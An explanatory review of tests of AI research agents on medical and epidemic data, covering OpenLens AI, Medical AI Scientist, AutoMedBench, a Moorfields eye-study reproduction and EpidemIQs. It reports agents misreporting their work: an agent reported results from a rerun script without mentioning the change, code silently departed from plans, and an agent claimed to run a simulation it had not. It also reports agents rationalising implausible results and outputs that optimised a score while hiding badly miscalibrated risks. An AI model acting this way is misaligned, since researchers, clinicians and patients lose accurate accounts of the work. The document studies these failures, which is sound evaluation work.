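Zhou and colleagues used a more direct method to look for leaks in work by other agents. Their benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems) includes hourly predictions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each prediction may use only what the hospital knew by that hour. They cut off the end of each patient's record, ran the agent's code again and compared the new alarms with the original ones for the remaining hours. The alarms should be the same if the code follows this rule.

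The alarms changed in three of the 13 runs tested, all by an agent called AIDE. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. In a separate experiment on hospital readmissions, another agent, AI Scientist v2, built one of its input variables partly from the outcome it was supposed to predict. The deletion test would also expose the problem in the cardiac arrest example, because removing everything the hospital added after the first day would change the predicted risks.

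### What the OpenLens AI test found

Cheng and Suo gave the system nine questions and ran each on two databases, for 18 tasks in total. To keep the running time manageable, they used only the intensive care part of MIMIC-IV and a demonstration version of eICU with about 2,500 stays. The language model was GLM-4.5-Air, a medium-sized model that a hospital can run on its own computers if patient data must stay on site.

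An LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's work, rated each result on the plan, the code, the validity of the results, the completeness of the paper and the quality of the conclusions. A score of 3 meant minor problems or none, 2 meant moderate problems that left the research valid, and 1 meant severe problems that made it fundamentally wrong. The table gives the average of the five scores for each task.

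| Question | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| How does age differ between male and female patients? | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| How many patients with pneumonia die in hospital? | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| What is the most common main diagnosis on admission? | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| How do missing laboratory tests bias models that predict sepsis? | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| How well do first-day data predict death within 30 days? | 1.8 | 2.6 |
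| How do age and other illnesses affect deaths from sepsis? | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| What causes intensive care stays of more than 14 days? | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| How do differences between hospitals distort models of mortality? | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Do models work as well for patients over 75? | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The averages fall from about 2.8 for the three easy questions to 2.5 for the middle three and 2.4 for the hard ones. Cheng and Suo conclude that the system is robust for routine statistics but still limited for open-ended questions about causes. Even on the hard questions, the manuscripts were coherent and looked ready for publication, so a reader could not have told the good analyses from the bad ones by the quality of the writing.

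An average is a poor summary of such scores because one fatal flaw makes a study worthless. A paper with invalid results and full marks for everything else gets (3 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 2.6, which looks respectable. Eleven of the 18 averages are 2.6 or lower, so each could include a score of 1, and each of the three lowest must include at least one. The judge therefore found a fatal flaw in between three and 11 of the 18 tasks.

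Two of the three lowest average scores were for questions that their databases cannot properly answer. eICU does not record deaths after discharge, which are needed to measure 30-day mortality. MIMIC-IV comes from a single hospital system, so it cannot show how differences between hospitals affect a model. A good statistician would have refused both tasks or changed the questions. Cheng and Suo do not explain the low scores, but these mismatches are a likely cause.

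The perfect score for the question about hospitals in eICU is also somewhat suspect. The question includes staff ratios among the differences to study, but eICU records only a hospital's region, size and teaching status, not its staffing. Either the manuscript mentioned this gap or the judge missed it. LLM judges can also disagree about the same work, so a single judge's scores are weak evidence that a result is valid.

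The four checks address real problems, but the test also does not show whether they reduce errors. Cheng and Suo did not run the same tasks with and without each check, or plant known errors and count how many the system caught. They also did not compare OpenLens AI with a general research agent.

### How Medical AI Scientist works

Medical AI Scientist mostly develops new AI models, such as one that grades eye disease from photographs, rather than investigating questions about patients, as in the lactate study. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide the system into three parts, each made up of several agents.

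The Idea Proposer searches medical and technical literature and develops a hypothesis from both. In one example, the task was to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. The system found papers on nerve degeneration across the retina and on local damage to blood vessels, and proposed a model with a separate path for each. An Assessor agent sends back weak ideas and rejects any that break ethical rules.

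The Experimental Executor turns the idea into a plan, writes the code and trains the model. Its Judger agent compares the behaviour of the code with the intended design and asks for corrections. The Manuscript Composer then writes the paper. Its Ethics Reviewer turns the policies of journals and conferences into instructions and makes sure the paper reports the origin, licence and ethical approval of every dataset. This check is useful because authors often leave out such details, but it covers only the statements about the data, not the analysis.

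Users can ask the system to reproduce a published method, develop a new one from papers they supply, or start from only a task and a dataset. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, Med-AI Bench, around these three modes. It covers 19 tasks with six kinds of data, including scans, surgical videos and hospital records. Each task has three published reference papers, one easy, one medium and one hard. Each paper is used in all three modes, which gives 19 × 3 × 3 = 171 cases.

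### What its developers measured

Medical AI Scientist's execution success rate was 91% when it reproduced a method, 93% when it worked from supplied papers and 86% when it started from a task. If each mode covered all 57 reference papers, that is 52, 53 and 49 successes. The rates without the surrounding system were 60% to 75% for GPT-5 and 40% to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The structured process prevents many crashes.

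Success, however, only meant that the program finished without errors, the training loss fell, and the run saved a valid file of model weights along with some test results. The loss measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones in the training data, and the weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The test results did not have to be good or correct. Leakage would not prevent success under this definition, since the loss usually falls faster when a model can see the answer. To save time, Wu and colleagues also ran the experiments on random samples of the datasets.

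Two LLM judges scored how faithfully the code followed the plan. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores for the core ideas were between 3.67 and 3.84, so the code could still differ meaningfully from the plan. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that if a design is too demanding, the code "may implicitly simplify or degrade certain components". Such a change would be a silent failure, because the model would still train even though it was no longer the one in the plan.

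The Manuscript Composer takes its numbers from the experiment logs but draws its diagrams of the model from the method specification. If the Executor drops a component and the Judger misses the omission, the paper can still show that component in a diagram next to results obtained without it.

To evaluate the manuscripts, Wu and colleagues recruited ten experts, each with more than five years of experience as a first author on AI in healthcare. The experts read 20 papers on grading diabetic retinopathy without knowing where they came from. Medical AI Scientist had written five. The other 15 were much-cited human papers, five each from the conferences MICCAI (a leading one on medical imaging), ISBI and BIBM. The organisers removed the original layouts so that formatting would not reveal the source.

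The AI papers scored about the same as the human papers on novelty, coherence, clarity and reproducibility. They scored somewhat lower on how thoroughly the experiments covered the subject (3.44 out of 5, against 3.68). This is an impressive result for five automatically generated manuscripts, and the blinding makes it more credible. But none of the five criteria measured whether the results were correct. The reproducibility score reflected whether a paper gave enough detail to repeat the experiment, not whether anyone had repeated it.

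An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the papers on a scale from 0 to 10. Medical AI Scientist's papers averaged 4.60, compared with 4.86 for MICCAI, 4.06 for BIBM and 3.74 for ISBI. Published papers from a leading conference averaged below 5, so the scores are more useful for comparing groups than for judging any one paper.

One of the system's papers also passed peer review at the International Conference on AI Scientists in 2025, which accepted 36.8% of 114 submissions. Wu and colleagues overstate this result when they call it early evidence of scientific validity, because reviewers usually assess what a manuscript reports and rarely run its code. A single acceptance also doesn't show how often the system produces acceptable work.

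### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A research agent's developers can claim that its code runs, that its papers read well, or that its findings are true. The first two claims could hold for the model with the cardiac arrest code. Its program finishes, its loss falls and it saves valid weights. A writer agent can describe the concordance of 0.87 clearly and trace it to the right output file. But the finding is false, because the model does not predict that well on the first day.

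| Test | What it examined | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLens AI, scores from an LLM judge | Plan, code, results, paper and conclusions | The papers are complete; weak evidence that the findings are true |
| Medical AI Scientist, execution rate | Completed training, falling loss, saved weights | The code runs |
| Medical AI Scientist, comparison of code and plan | Whether the planned components are in the code | The code partly follows the plan |
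| Medical AI Scientist, blinded expert review | Five qualities of the written paper | The papers read well |
| Medical AI Scientist, automated review | The written paper | The papers read well |
| Medical AI Scientist, conference acceptance | One submitted paper | That paper convinced its reviewers |

Only OpenLens AI's judge was meant to assess whether the results were valid, and it had no existing expert analysis to compare them with. The data-to-paper experiment used older models but gave firmer evidence about validity, because people checked the conclusions.

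The claims partly depend on one another. Code must run before it can produce a true finding, so a higher execution rate is progress. A clear paper also makes errors easier to find. But if the writing improves faster than the analysis, readers may trust the results too much, because they often take careful prose as a sign of careful work.

### What scores for each stage reveal

Even when the correct answers are known, a final score may not show why an agent failed. *Towards Medical AutoResearch with Agentic AI Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents AutoMedBench, a test that scores each stage of the work as well as the final result. Its 24 tasks involve medical images, such as outlining a kidney tumour in a scan or writing a report on a chest X-ray. Agents may use existing AI models but may not train new ones, and they do not write manuscripts.

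Every run has five stages. The agent plans the work, sets up the software, validates the method on a trial case, processes all the images and submits the results. An LLM judge scores the first three stages, and fixed rules score the last two. Validation makes up 35% of the resulting workflow score, the largest share, followed by planning at 25%. The overall score is the average of the workflow score and a task score, which measures how well the submitted results match correct answers the agent never sees.

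Suppose one agent does everything properly except that it skips validation. Its workflow score is 65, and if its task score is 55, its overall score is 60. Another agent validates carefully but chooses a weak model for the images, so it gets 100 for workflow and 20 for the task, which also gives an overall score of 60. A developer can't tell from the overall score whether an agent needs a compulsory trial run, like the first, or a better image model, like the second.

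The task score can also hide differences between agents. *Towards Medical AutoResearch*, the project's website from UC Santa Cruz and NVIDIA, defines the score for outlining organs and tumours as the accuracy of the outlines multiplied by the share of scans completed. An agent that outlines half the scans perfectly therefore gets the same 50% as one that outlines all of them with 50% accuracy. The score for the processing stage separates the two because it counts the finished files.

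Liu and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, usually running each task ten times at each level of help. On average, the agents were best at setup and worst at validation. They could get a program to run, but often applied it to all the images without properly checking a trial result. All six also had higher workflow scores than task scores, which shows that an agent can go through every visible step of a study and still produce a poor result.

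The researchers also labelled the errors in the record of each run. Failures to verify or recover made up 37.7% of the labels, and faults in the submission, such as missing files or wrong formats, made up 38.1%. Misunderstandings of the task made up only 0.9%. Runs with one type of error scored 48% lower overall than runs with none, although hard tasks may explain part of this gap by causing both more errors and lower scores.

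A simple rule can detect a missing file and reject the submission. Skipped validation is more dangerous in medical research because the output still looks complete. An agent can submit a correctly named file for every patient, each containing an empty outline. A person who opened one of these files would see the problem at once.

The share of misunderstandings would probably be higher in studies of patient records. AutoMedBench's instructions specify what agents must deliver and how they will be scored, but whoever plans a clinical study has to make choices such as how to define "lactate on admission".

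In the easier version of each task, agents received a suitable method and hints for the early stages. Four of the six models had better workflow scores with this help, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 78.9 to 66.0. The best agents were better at finishing after several errors, and did not simply make the fewest. However, a run counted as finished if the evaluator could score its output, whatever the quality.

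### When a good score still hides a bad model

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark uses newer agents and comes closer to clinical data studies. Its 15 tasks involve using patient data to predict outcomes such as death in intensive care or the return of breast cancer, and the agents never see the test patients' outcomes. Most tasks are scored by how well a model ranks patients by risk. Two of the four agents, Codex and Autoresearch, each beat a simple standard model on 14 of the 15 tasks.

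However, their predicted risks were about three times as far from the actual risks as those of the simple model. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the event. For deaths in intensive care in MIMIC-IV, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 2 percentage points for the simple model and 14 to 27 points for the four agents. All four ranked patients slightly better than the simple model. A doctor using such a model to decide whom to treat would have the patients in roughly the right order, but the predicted risks would be badly wrong.

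Three-quarters of the extra calibration error came from 14% of the valid runs. In these runs, the agent had combined several models by averaging patients' ranks and then submitted the average as a probability. This gives a patient in the middle of the ranking a risk of about 50%, even if only one patient in ten dies. Ranks are adequate for the score the agents had to maximise, so that score did not penalise the mistake.

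When Zhou and colleagues told the agents to aim for good calibration as well as good ranking on the readmission task, the average calibration error fell from 17.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and the ranking did not get worse. The error also depended on the language model. Across all tasks, Codex had an average error of 8.6 points with Qwen3.8 Flash, the model in the main experiment, and 2.9 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

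Other errors were visible only in the code. In survival studies, some patients leave early or are still alive when the study ends, and the analysis must count them only for the time they were observed. Eight of 79 valid survival submissions handled these patients incorrectly in part of their model. Some treated them as if they had died. One added 100,000 to their follow-up times, so the software counted them as observed for the entire study. All eight still scored higher than the simple model on patients whose outcomes the agents had never seen.

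Agents also rarely checked whether their models performed worse for some groups of patients, comparing performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid runs. In every valid run on the four tasks about deaths in intensive care, the model was worst at ranking the oldest third of patients.

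## The Moorfields test: an agent repeats a published eye-disease analysis

The tests of OpenLens AI and Medical AI Scientist left open whether the findings were true. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had a firmer standard. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, the data behind a published study of an eye disease, and compared its numbers and code with the original analysis. (Yilan Wu, the first author, is not the Wu of the Medical AI Scientist paper.)

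Eighteen of the runs included a data analysis, and 17 of those finished. Only one matched the original in cohort, model formula and main hazard ratio. The agent's written plan for that run was the least specific in the study.

### The study the agent had to repeat

*Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor* (Fu, Keenan and colleagues, 2020) followed 7,802 patients with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which leaky new blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. All received injections of ranibizumab or aflibercept, drugs that hold back those vessels, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London between 2008 and 2020. The study includes only the first eye treated in each patient.

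Clinics score vision by how many letters a person can read on a standard chart with five letters to a line. A score of 70 is roughly the standard for driving in Britain, and 35 means severe sight loss. Fu and colleagues found that eyes took a median of 2.0 years to reach 70 letters, stayed there for a median of 1.1 years, and took a median of 8.7 years to fall to 35. Eyes that started with better vision reached 70 letters sooner, with a hazard ratio of 1.43 for every five extra letters. A hazard ratio above 1 is favourable here because the event is an improvement in vision.

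The researchers released their data and their code, written in the statistical language R, so an agent's results can be checked against exact values. For the time to reach 70 letters, the reference values are a cohort of 5,978 eyes (presumably those that started below 70), a hazard ratio of 1.434 and a concordance of 0.749.

Three of the five people who tested the agent, including Fu, also co-authored the original study. They knew the analysis well, which helps in finding errors, but they may also have been inclined to count any departure from their own paper as a mistake.

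### Three levels of instruction

In nine runs, the agent received only the data and a description of the variables, and had to propose two research questions. In another nine, it also received the aim, stated as the three outcomes, and had to write and carry out a statistical analysis plan. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan that Wu and colleagues had drafted from the methods section of the original paper. The three levels imitate a junior researcher with a dataset but no question, one with an aim set by a supervisor, and one with a finished protocol.

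At each level, the agent ran three times in each of three modes. Chat is an ordinary conversation in which the agent cannot run programs by itself. In Code, the agent writes and runs programs on the user's computer. In Cowork, it has the most freedom and can choose its own programming language. The researchers never gave the agent the original paper or its code.

### Why the answers were probably not from memory

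The published study might have been in the model's training data, so Wu and colleagues asked the model about the study in separate sessions with no files attached. The model could give the published results, including the 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43. However, it got the variable names wrong and could not reproduce the original code or give two unpublished statistics about the intervals between injections.

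The agent very likely calculated its results, and the best evidence is its mistakes. If it had recited the paper, it would have reported 5,978 eyes, but most of the runs given only the study's aim reported 5,794. One run reported a hazard ratio of 1.329, although the model could recall the correct value, 1.43. The written summaries also used the calculated figures. Being able to recall the correct value did not help the agent notice its error.

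Wu and colleagues accept that the model's exposure to the paper could still have steered its plans towards survival methods and suitable variables. The wrong variable names came from an R package by other people, and at least one such package, eyedata, includes the same Moorfields records in its *amd* dataset. The model's training data may therefore have included the records in another form. This makes the good plans weaker evidence that the model is skilled than the faulty code is that it makes mistakes.

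### Results of the 18 analyses

The hazard ratios in the table are for reaching 70 letters, per five letters of starting vision.

| Run | Eyes | Injection count in the formula | Hazard ratio | Written summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | 5,978 | No | 1.434 | – |
| Aim only, Chat 1 | 5,794 | Script crashed | None | Minor issue |
| Aim only, Chat 2 | 5,794 | No | 1.44 (given as 1.075 per letter) | Satisfactory |
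| Aim only, Chat 3 | 5,794 | In some form | 1.44 (given as 1.075 per letter) | Satisfactory |
| Aim only, Code 1 to 3 | 5,794 | In some form | 1.44 (given as 1.075 per letter) | One satisfactory, two with minor issues |
| Aim only, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | No | 1.427 | Satisfactory |
| Aim only, Cowork 2 | 5,978 | Yes | 1.329 | Minor issue |
| Aim only, Cowork 3 | 5,794 | In some form | 1.427 | False claim about a drug |
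| Detailed plan, Chat 1 and 2 | 5,978 | Yes | 1.260 and 1.219 | Minor issues |
| Detailed plan, Chat 3 | 5,978 | Yes | about 1.43 | Satisfactory |
| Detailed plan, Code 1 | 5,978 | Yes | 1.264 | Minor issue |
| Detailed plan, Code 2 and 3 | 5,978 | Yes | 1.436 and about 1.43 | Satisfactory |
| Detailed plan, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | Yes | 1.433 | Satisfactory |
| Detailed plan, Cowork 2 | 5,809 | Yes | 1.261 | Reversed effect |
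| Detailed plan, Cowork 3 | No output | – | – | – |

### The 184 missing eyes

All six Chat and Code runs that were given only the aim lost the same 184 eyes because they used a strict inequality, such as "greater than" where the reference uses "greater than or equal to". This excluded every eye exactly on the boundary. Wu and colleagues report the loss only for these six runs in their text, but their results table also shows it in the third Cowork run.

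The median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, and the other estimates also hardly changed. A Cowork run with the 184 eyes and another without them both had a hazard ratio of 1.427, and five of the runs without them matched the reference concordance of 0.749.

The paper doesn't show the faulty line of code, but these figures would make sense if the missing eyes had only one visit and therefore a follow-up time of zero. Such an eye adds almost no information to the model, so removing it changes little except the cohort's size. Wu and colleagues do list omitting survival times at time zero as one of the agent's silent errors.

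If this is what happened, the mistake did almost no harm here, but the same line of code could do a lot of harm in another study. In the lactate example, keeping only patients with more than zero days of survival would remove everyone who died on the day of admission, who probably had some of the highest lactate values. A loss of 3% of the cohort could easily be mistaken for missing data.

### The injection count

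The detailed plan mostly corrected the cohort. Seven of the eight completed runs had 5,978 eyes. The paper's text gives this number for all eight, but its table shows 5,809 for the second Cowork run. But all eight made another mistake by including the number of injections in the Cox formula, although the plan explicitly left it out and explained why.

The number of injections is difficult to use as a variable because it grows while the patient waits for the outcome. An eye that reaches 70 letters after three months may have had three injections by then, and one that takes four years may have had 25. If the model uses these totals, fewer injections appear to lead to faster improvement, when the total is low because the eye improved quickly.

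One way to avoid this is to give each interval of follow-up its own row with the count at that time, a layout statisticians call a counting process. The Swiss infection data in the data-to-paper experiment needed the same layout. When given the detailed plan, the Moorfields agent built the intervals as instructed but still added the count to the formula.

In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision was between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.434. The lowest value, 1.219, is 15% below the reference, but the error compounds over larger differences in starting vision. For an eye that starts 20 letters ahead of another, the hazard ratio is 1.434⁴ ≈ 4.2 in the reference analysis and 1.219⁴ ≈ 2.2 in that run.

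In the other four runs, the hazard ratio stayed close to 1.43 even though the formula included the same variable. Wu and colleagues don't explain this, but the scripts may have coded the count differently. Anyone who checked only the main result would have approved these four runs.

The right treatment of the injection count is also less clear than the paper suggests. The text and the table's reference row exclude it, but a footnote to the same table lists it as a required variable that the agent should have allowed to change over time. Fu and colleagues' abstract reports the number of injections as a predictor, with a hazard ratio of 1.12, so at least one of their models must have included it. The agent clearly failed to follow its written instructions, but the study does not show which model is better.

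The detailed plan did not help the agent reproduce the hazard ratio. With all results converted to the same unit, seven of the nine runs given only the aim came close to the reference value, compared with four of the eight completed runs given the detailed plan. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but the plan also required a more complicated data layout, which gave the agent more opportunities to make mistakes.

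### A correct result that looks wrong

Five of the runs with only the aim reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision. Next to the published 1.43, this looks as if the effect had almost disappeared. But 1.075 is the ratio for one letter, and for five letters it is

1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44

so the calculation was right. Wu and colleagues count this as a lack of basic clinical judgement because eye doctors usually think in lines of five letters. That seems harsh for a correct number with a stated unit. The danger comes later, for example if someone combines hazard ratios from several studies and assumes that they all use five letters. (The paper's text names four runs with this problem, but the table marks five.)

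### How two runs reached false clinical claims

The second Cowork run with the detailed plan had the most serious errors. The agent switched from R to Python and divided the follow-up into too many intervals, which produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867.

Wu and colleagues blame the extra intervals and differences between software libraries. The injection count may also have contributed. If the software compares rows instead of eyes, rows from late in treatment have both longer times and higher counts, so the count indicates which row comes later. The model then appears to predict well even though it has no more information about the patients. The output contains no sign of a problem, and a reader would probably take 0.867 as a success. Checking the number of rows would have exposed the error, because the data had about 14 rows per eye instead of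 six.

This run also reversed the effect of starting vision on how long an eye keeps 70 letters. The agent wrote in its summary that "higher baseline VA was paradoxically associated with shorter duration of sustained ≥70" (VA is visual acuity). An eye doctor would expect the opposite, since an eye that starts further above 70 letters should take longer to fall below that level. The word "paradoxically" shows that the agent had noticed the conflict, but it offered an explanation for the result instead of going back to the code.

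In the third Cowork run given only the aim, the agent concluded that aflibercept was better than ranibizumab at getting eyes to 70 letters. Fu and colleagues had found no difference between the drugs for this outcome. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented the statistical significance or read too much into a real number. The run's hazard ratio for starting vision, 1.427, was close to the reference, so an agent can get the main result right and still make a false claim about treatment.

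Even a significant difference between the drugs would have been weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues found that the choice of drug overlapped with when patients were treated. Comparing the drugs therefore partly means comparing earlier care with later care. The agent's runs also gave different results for the drugs. In the first Code run with the detailed plan, the agent found no drug effect on any outcome, although the original analysis showed one for the decline to 35 letters.

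### Good plans, faulty code

The agent's nine plans were good. In all of them, it chose the Cox model and survival curves and named the main groups of variables to adjust for. It also proposed more advanced methods. One was a competing-risks analysis, which accounts for patients who stop treatment before the outcome can occur. Another was a landmark analysis, which groups patients only by what has happened up to a fixed date, so that the time they had to get through to qualify for a group doesn't count in that group's favor.

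The two runs with the best plans produced the two worst analyses. In the first Chat run, the plan treated vision as a continuous variable, scaled per five letters, and left out the injection count. The script instead categorized vision, and it crashed. The agent then corrected the script, ran it again and reported the new results without mentioning the change. A reader checking those results could easily open the failed script by mistake.

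In the second Cowork run, the plan also excluded the injection count, but the code included it. The hazard ratio was 1.329 and the concordance 0.668. The first Cowork run had the least specific plan but produced the only analysis that was right in all three main respects.

The nine plans show that a reviewer cannot approve an analysis just by reading its plan. The code may depart from the plan, for example by using the wrong variable in a formula, and only someone who reads the code will see this. Nine plans are too few to show that the quality of a plan has no effect on the quality of the code.

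Wu and colleagues suggest that language models generate prose and code through functionally distinct processes, or that the model lost track of the plan in a long session, but they tested neither idea. They also suggest that models reproduce what a plan describes more reliably than they leave out what it excludes, and this explanation fits the results better. All eight completed runs that used the detailed plan included the variable it had excluded, while nearly all of them followed its rules for the cohort.

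Their taxonomy sorts the errors by where they enter the work:

- Some are already in the plan. The three Code plans had identical gaps, and one Chat plan stated only that the injection count "may be used".
- The largest group arises between the plan and the code, including the wrong cohort boundary, the switch to Python and the failure to test the model's assumptions.
- Others arise when the agent reports the output, such as the undisclosed second run.
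- The last group consists of false conclusions in the narrative, such as the claim about aflibercept.

The researchers also give a likely cause for each type of error, but the experiment didn't test those causes. They use the taxonomy as part of a seven-part framework for evaluating other agents.

### Why agreement between runs is not validation

Running the analysis several times and trusting the choices most runs agreed on would have failed as a check in this study. Seven of the nine runs given only the aim chose the wrong cohort, and all eight completed runs given the detailed plan included the injection count.

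Repeating an analysis helps catch random mistakes, because two runs are unlikely to make the same one, but it doesn't help with mistakes the model tends to make in every run. The agent apparently used a strict inequality by default when the instructions did not specify the boundary, so each repetition was likely to exclude the same eyes. Switching from Chat to Code did not help either, because both modes used the same model.

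Disagreement between runs is more useful. Four of the eight runs with the detailed plan gave hazard ratios close to 1.43, and the other four gave hazard ratios between 1.22 and 1.26. A user who saw this split would know that something was wrong, but not which four runs to believe.

The survival medians are another reason for caution. Wu and colleagues suggest this part of the analysis may be dependable because its results were so consistent. The runs gave a median of 0.54 years for how long eyes keep 70 letters, but Fu and colleagues report 1.1 years, as does *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (2020), the public download page for the data. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

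The agent may have ended the period at the first score below 70, while the original analysis used a different rule. Or the public data and code may no longer produce the published figure. The close agreement between runs doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What the agent did well

The researchers compared the agent's results text with the program output line by line and found that it had copied the figures correctly in nearly all runs. Most of its summaries also avoided claiming that one thing caused another, a common error in reports of observational studies.

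Of the 17 written summaries, eight were satisfactory in their interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the original paper, and two had serious problems. According to the text, the other seven each had a minor issue in one of these areas, but the table lists issues in two areas for three of them.

A satisfactory summary did not mean that the code was correct, though. Seven of the eight satisfactory summaries came from runs that had either lost the 184 eyes or included the injection count, contrary to the plan. Some of the criticisms may be unfair to the agent, however. The reviewers marked down one Code summary partly because it reported an effect of ethnicity that was not in the original paper, but that effect could still be real.

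The agent also proposed sensible research questions when it had only the data. Its 18 questions averaged 4.2 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 5. Questions about the first course of injections were easy to answer with the data but not very new. The more original questions, such as why outcomes differ between ethnic groups, often needed information missing from the data. The abstract credits Cowork alone with three of the more unusual themes, but the discussion attributes two of them to Code. The study is therefore poor evidence that greater autonomy leads to more original questions.

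### Flaws in the reference analysis

Wu and colleagues tested the original analysis and found that several important variables, including starting vision, violated the Cox model's assumption of a constant hazard ratio. An agent can therefore match the reference value of 1.434 to three decimal places and still describe patients' outcomes poorly. The original code also didn't specify which rows belonged to the same patient. This omission mainly affects how certain the estimates appear.

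The agent had not seen this code but made the same omissions. In the original runs, it never tested whether the hazard ratios were constant over time or whether overlapping variables made the estimates unstable. In one plan-guided Code run, the agent mentioned the assumption of constant hazard ratios in the text but wrote no code to check it.

In follow-up runs, Wu and colleagues told the agent to carry out these checks and deal with any violations, and it did so in 17 of 18. Their results section gives this number for the check on overlapping variables, but their discussion gives it for the check on constant hazard ratios. They also say that two Code runs fixed violations without being asked, although the prompt included that request. Still, the follow-up shows that the agent could do this work but needed to be asked.

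Some differences from the published results may also come from the data. According to eyedata, the original analysis used age as a continuous variable, but the public version doesn't include it in that form, to protect patients' privacy. One plan-guided Chat run lost marks because it found no significant effect of age, while the published hazard ratio was 0.88 per five years. The coarser age data may partly explain this difference.

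The study covers one dataset and one model, with three runs for each combination of mode and instructions. Newer models have superseded Sonnet 4.6, so its error rates are not a good estimate for agents in use now. The dataset was already clean, so the agent did not have to join hospital tables or deal with an age recorded as "> 89". Messier records would probably have led to more errors. Repeating this exact test on newer models would be less informative because the answers and typical mistakes are now public. Wu and colleagues recommend using unpublished local data instead.

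### EpidemIQs: a bug mistaken for a finding

The agent explained away the reversed effect, which should have been a warning sign. Something similar happened in a multi-agent system that simulates epidemics and uses no patient records, described in *EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025). The system takes a question about how a disease spreads through a network of contacts, builds a model, runs the simulation and writes the paper. It uses GPT-4.1 and related models, and a run takes about 20 minutes and costs $1.57.

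One question was how an epidemic changes when contacts between people come and go. The simulation software could handle only fixed networks of contacts, so in one trial an agent wrote its own program. This program updated people's states in the wrong order, so the people infected at the start recovered too early to keep the disease spreading, and the simulated outbreak was too small. The agent that analysed the data noticed a large gap between the simulation and the mathematical prediction, but attributed it to the changing contacts.

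This explanation was tempting because changing contacts can slow an epidemic, and in successful trials they led to smaller and slower outbreaks. The bug pushed the result in the expected direction, so it looked like a strong version of a real effect. In the Moorfields test, the reversed result contradicted what a doctor would expect, and the agent still found a way to explain it. An agent's plausible explanation is therefore little evidence that an odd result is real.

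EpidemIQs completed all 100 of its test trials. Experts judged 79% of them successful, meaning the conclusion was correct and the simulation supported it. The success rate was lowest, at 65%, for the question about changing contacts. About 60% of the failures came from errors in logic or method, and another 30% from convenient but wrong assumptions.

An LLM judge gave the papers an average of 9.04 out of 10, compared with 7.98 from human reviewers. The gap was larger for a single agent that did the whole job with the same tools. Its conclusions held up in only about a quarter of trials. Human reviewers gave its papers between 4.6 and 6.3, depending on the question and the model, while the judge gave them between 7.3 and 8.6. The judge saw only the manuscript, but the human reviewers could also inspect the code and the output. They sometimes found that the agent had claimed to run a random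 simulation when it had only solved a set of equations.

The agents in EpidemIQs did catch some of each other's mistakes. One task was to work out how many people to vaccinate if only those with exactly ten contacts get the vaccine. This strategy can stop the epidemic only if about a tenth of the population has ten contacts. Some trials began with a Poisson network, a standard choice in which the number of contacts varies as it would by chance. With an average of three contacts, fewer than one person in a thousand would have exactly ten, which is too few for the strategy to work.

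EpidemIQs simulated the Poisson network alongside a more suitable one, found that the Poisson network had too few people to vaccinate, and used the other. The single agent stayed with the Poisson network and never found the correct threshold.

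## The health-survey papers: many analyses and selective reporting

The errors in the Moorfields test were inside single analyses, for example in a cohort boundary or a model formula. A paper can also mislead when its code is correct, if someone ran many analyses and reported only those with the result they wanted. Readers can rarely detect this selective reporting because the paper contains no trace of the other analyses. A recent surge of papers based on one American health survey shows how the problem can grow, although it is unclear how much AI contributed.

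### The surge in NHANES papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. It recruits about 10,000 new people for each two-year survey, and the latest release has more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages load them straight into a statistics program. An analyst can test whether one variable is associated with a disease, then swap in another variable and rerun the same code.

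In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two publication databases for titles that contained "NHANES", a word for association or correlation, and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept papers that linked a single main factor to a health condition and reported a statistically significant result. This left 341 papers in 147 journals.

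| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020 | 25 in seven years |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The search was narrow, so it missed many similar papers, and the growth it found may partly reflect a fashion in titles. But a simple PubMed search for NHANES also shows rapid growth, from 4,926 papers in 2023 to 7,876 in 2024.

Many of the papers used only part of the available data. Half covered four years or less, although the survey has run continuously since 1999. Suchak and colleagues looked more closely at 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a number calculated from blood cell counts. They report that only four used every available year, but their table shows three. Two papers linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although both could have used data from 1999 to 2020.

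Researchers can have good reasons to leave out some years. The pandemic cut short the 2019–2020 survey, for example, so stopping at 2018 is defensible. But if a paper doesn't explain its choice, readers can't tell whether the analyst tried other periods first.

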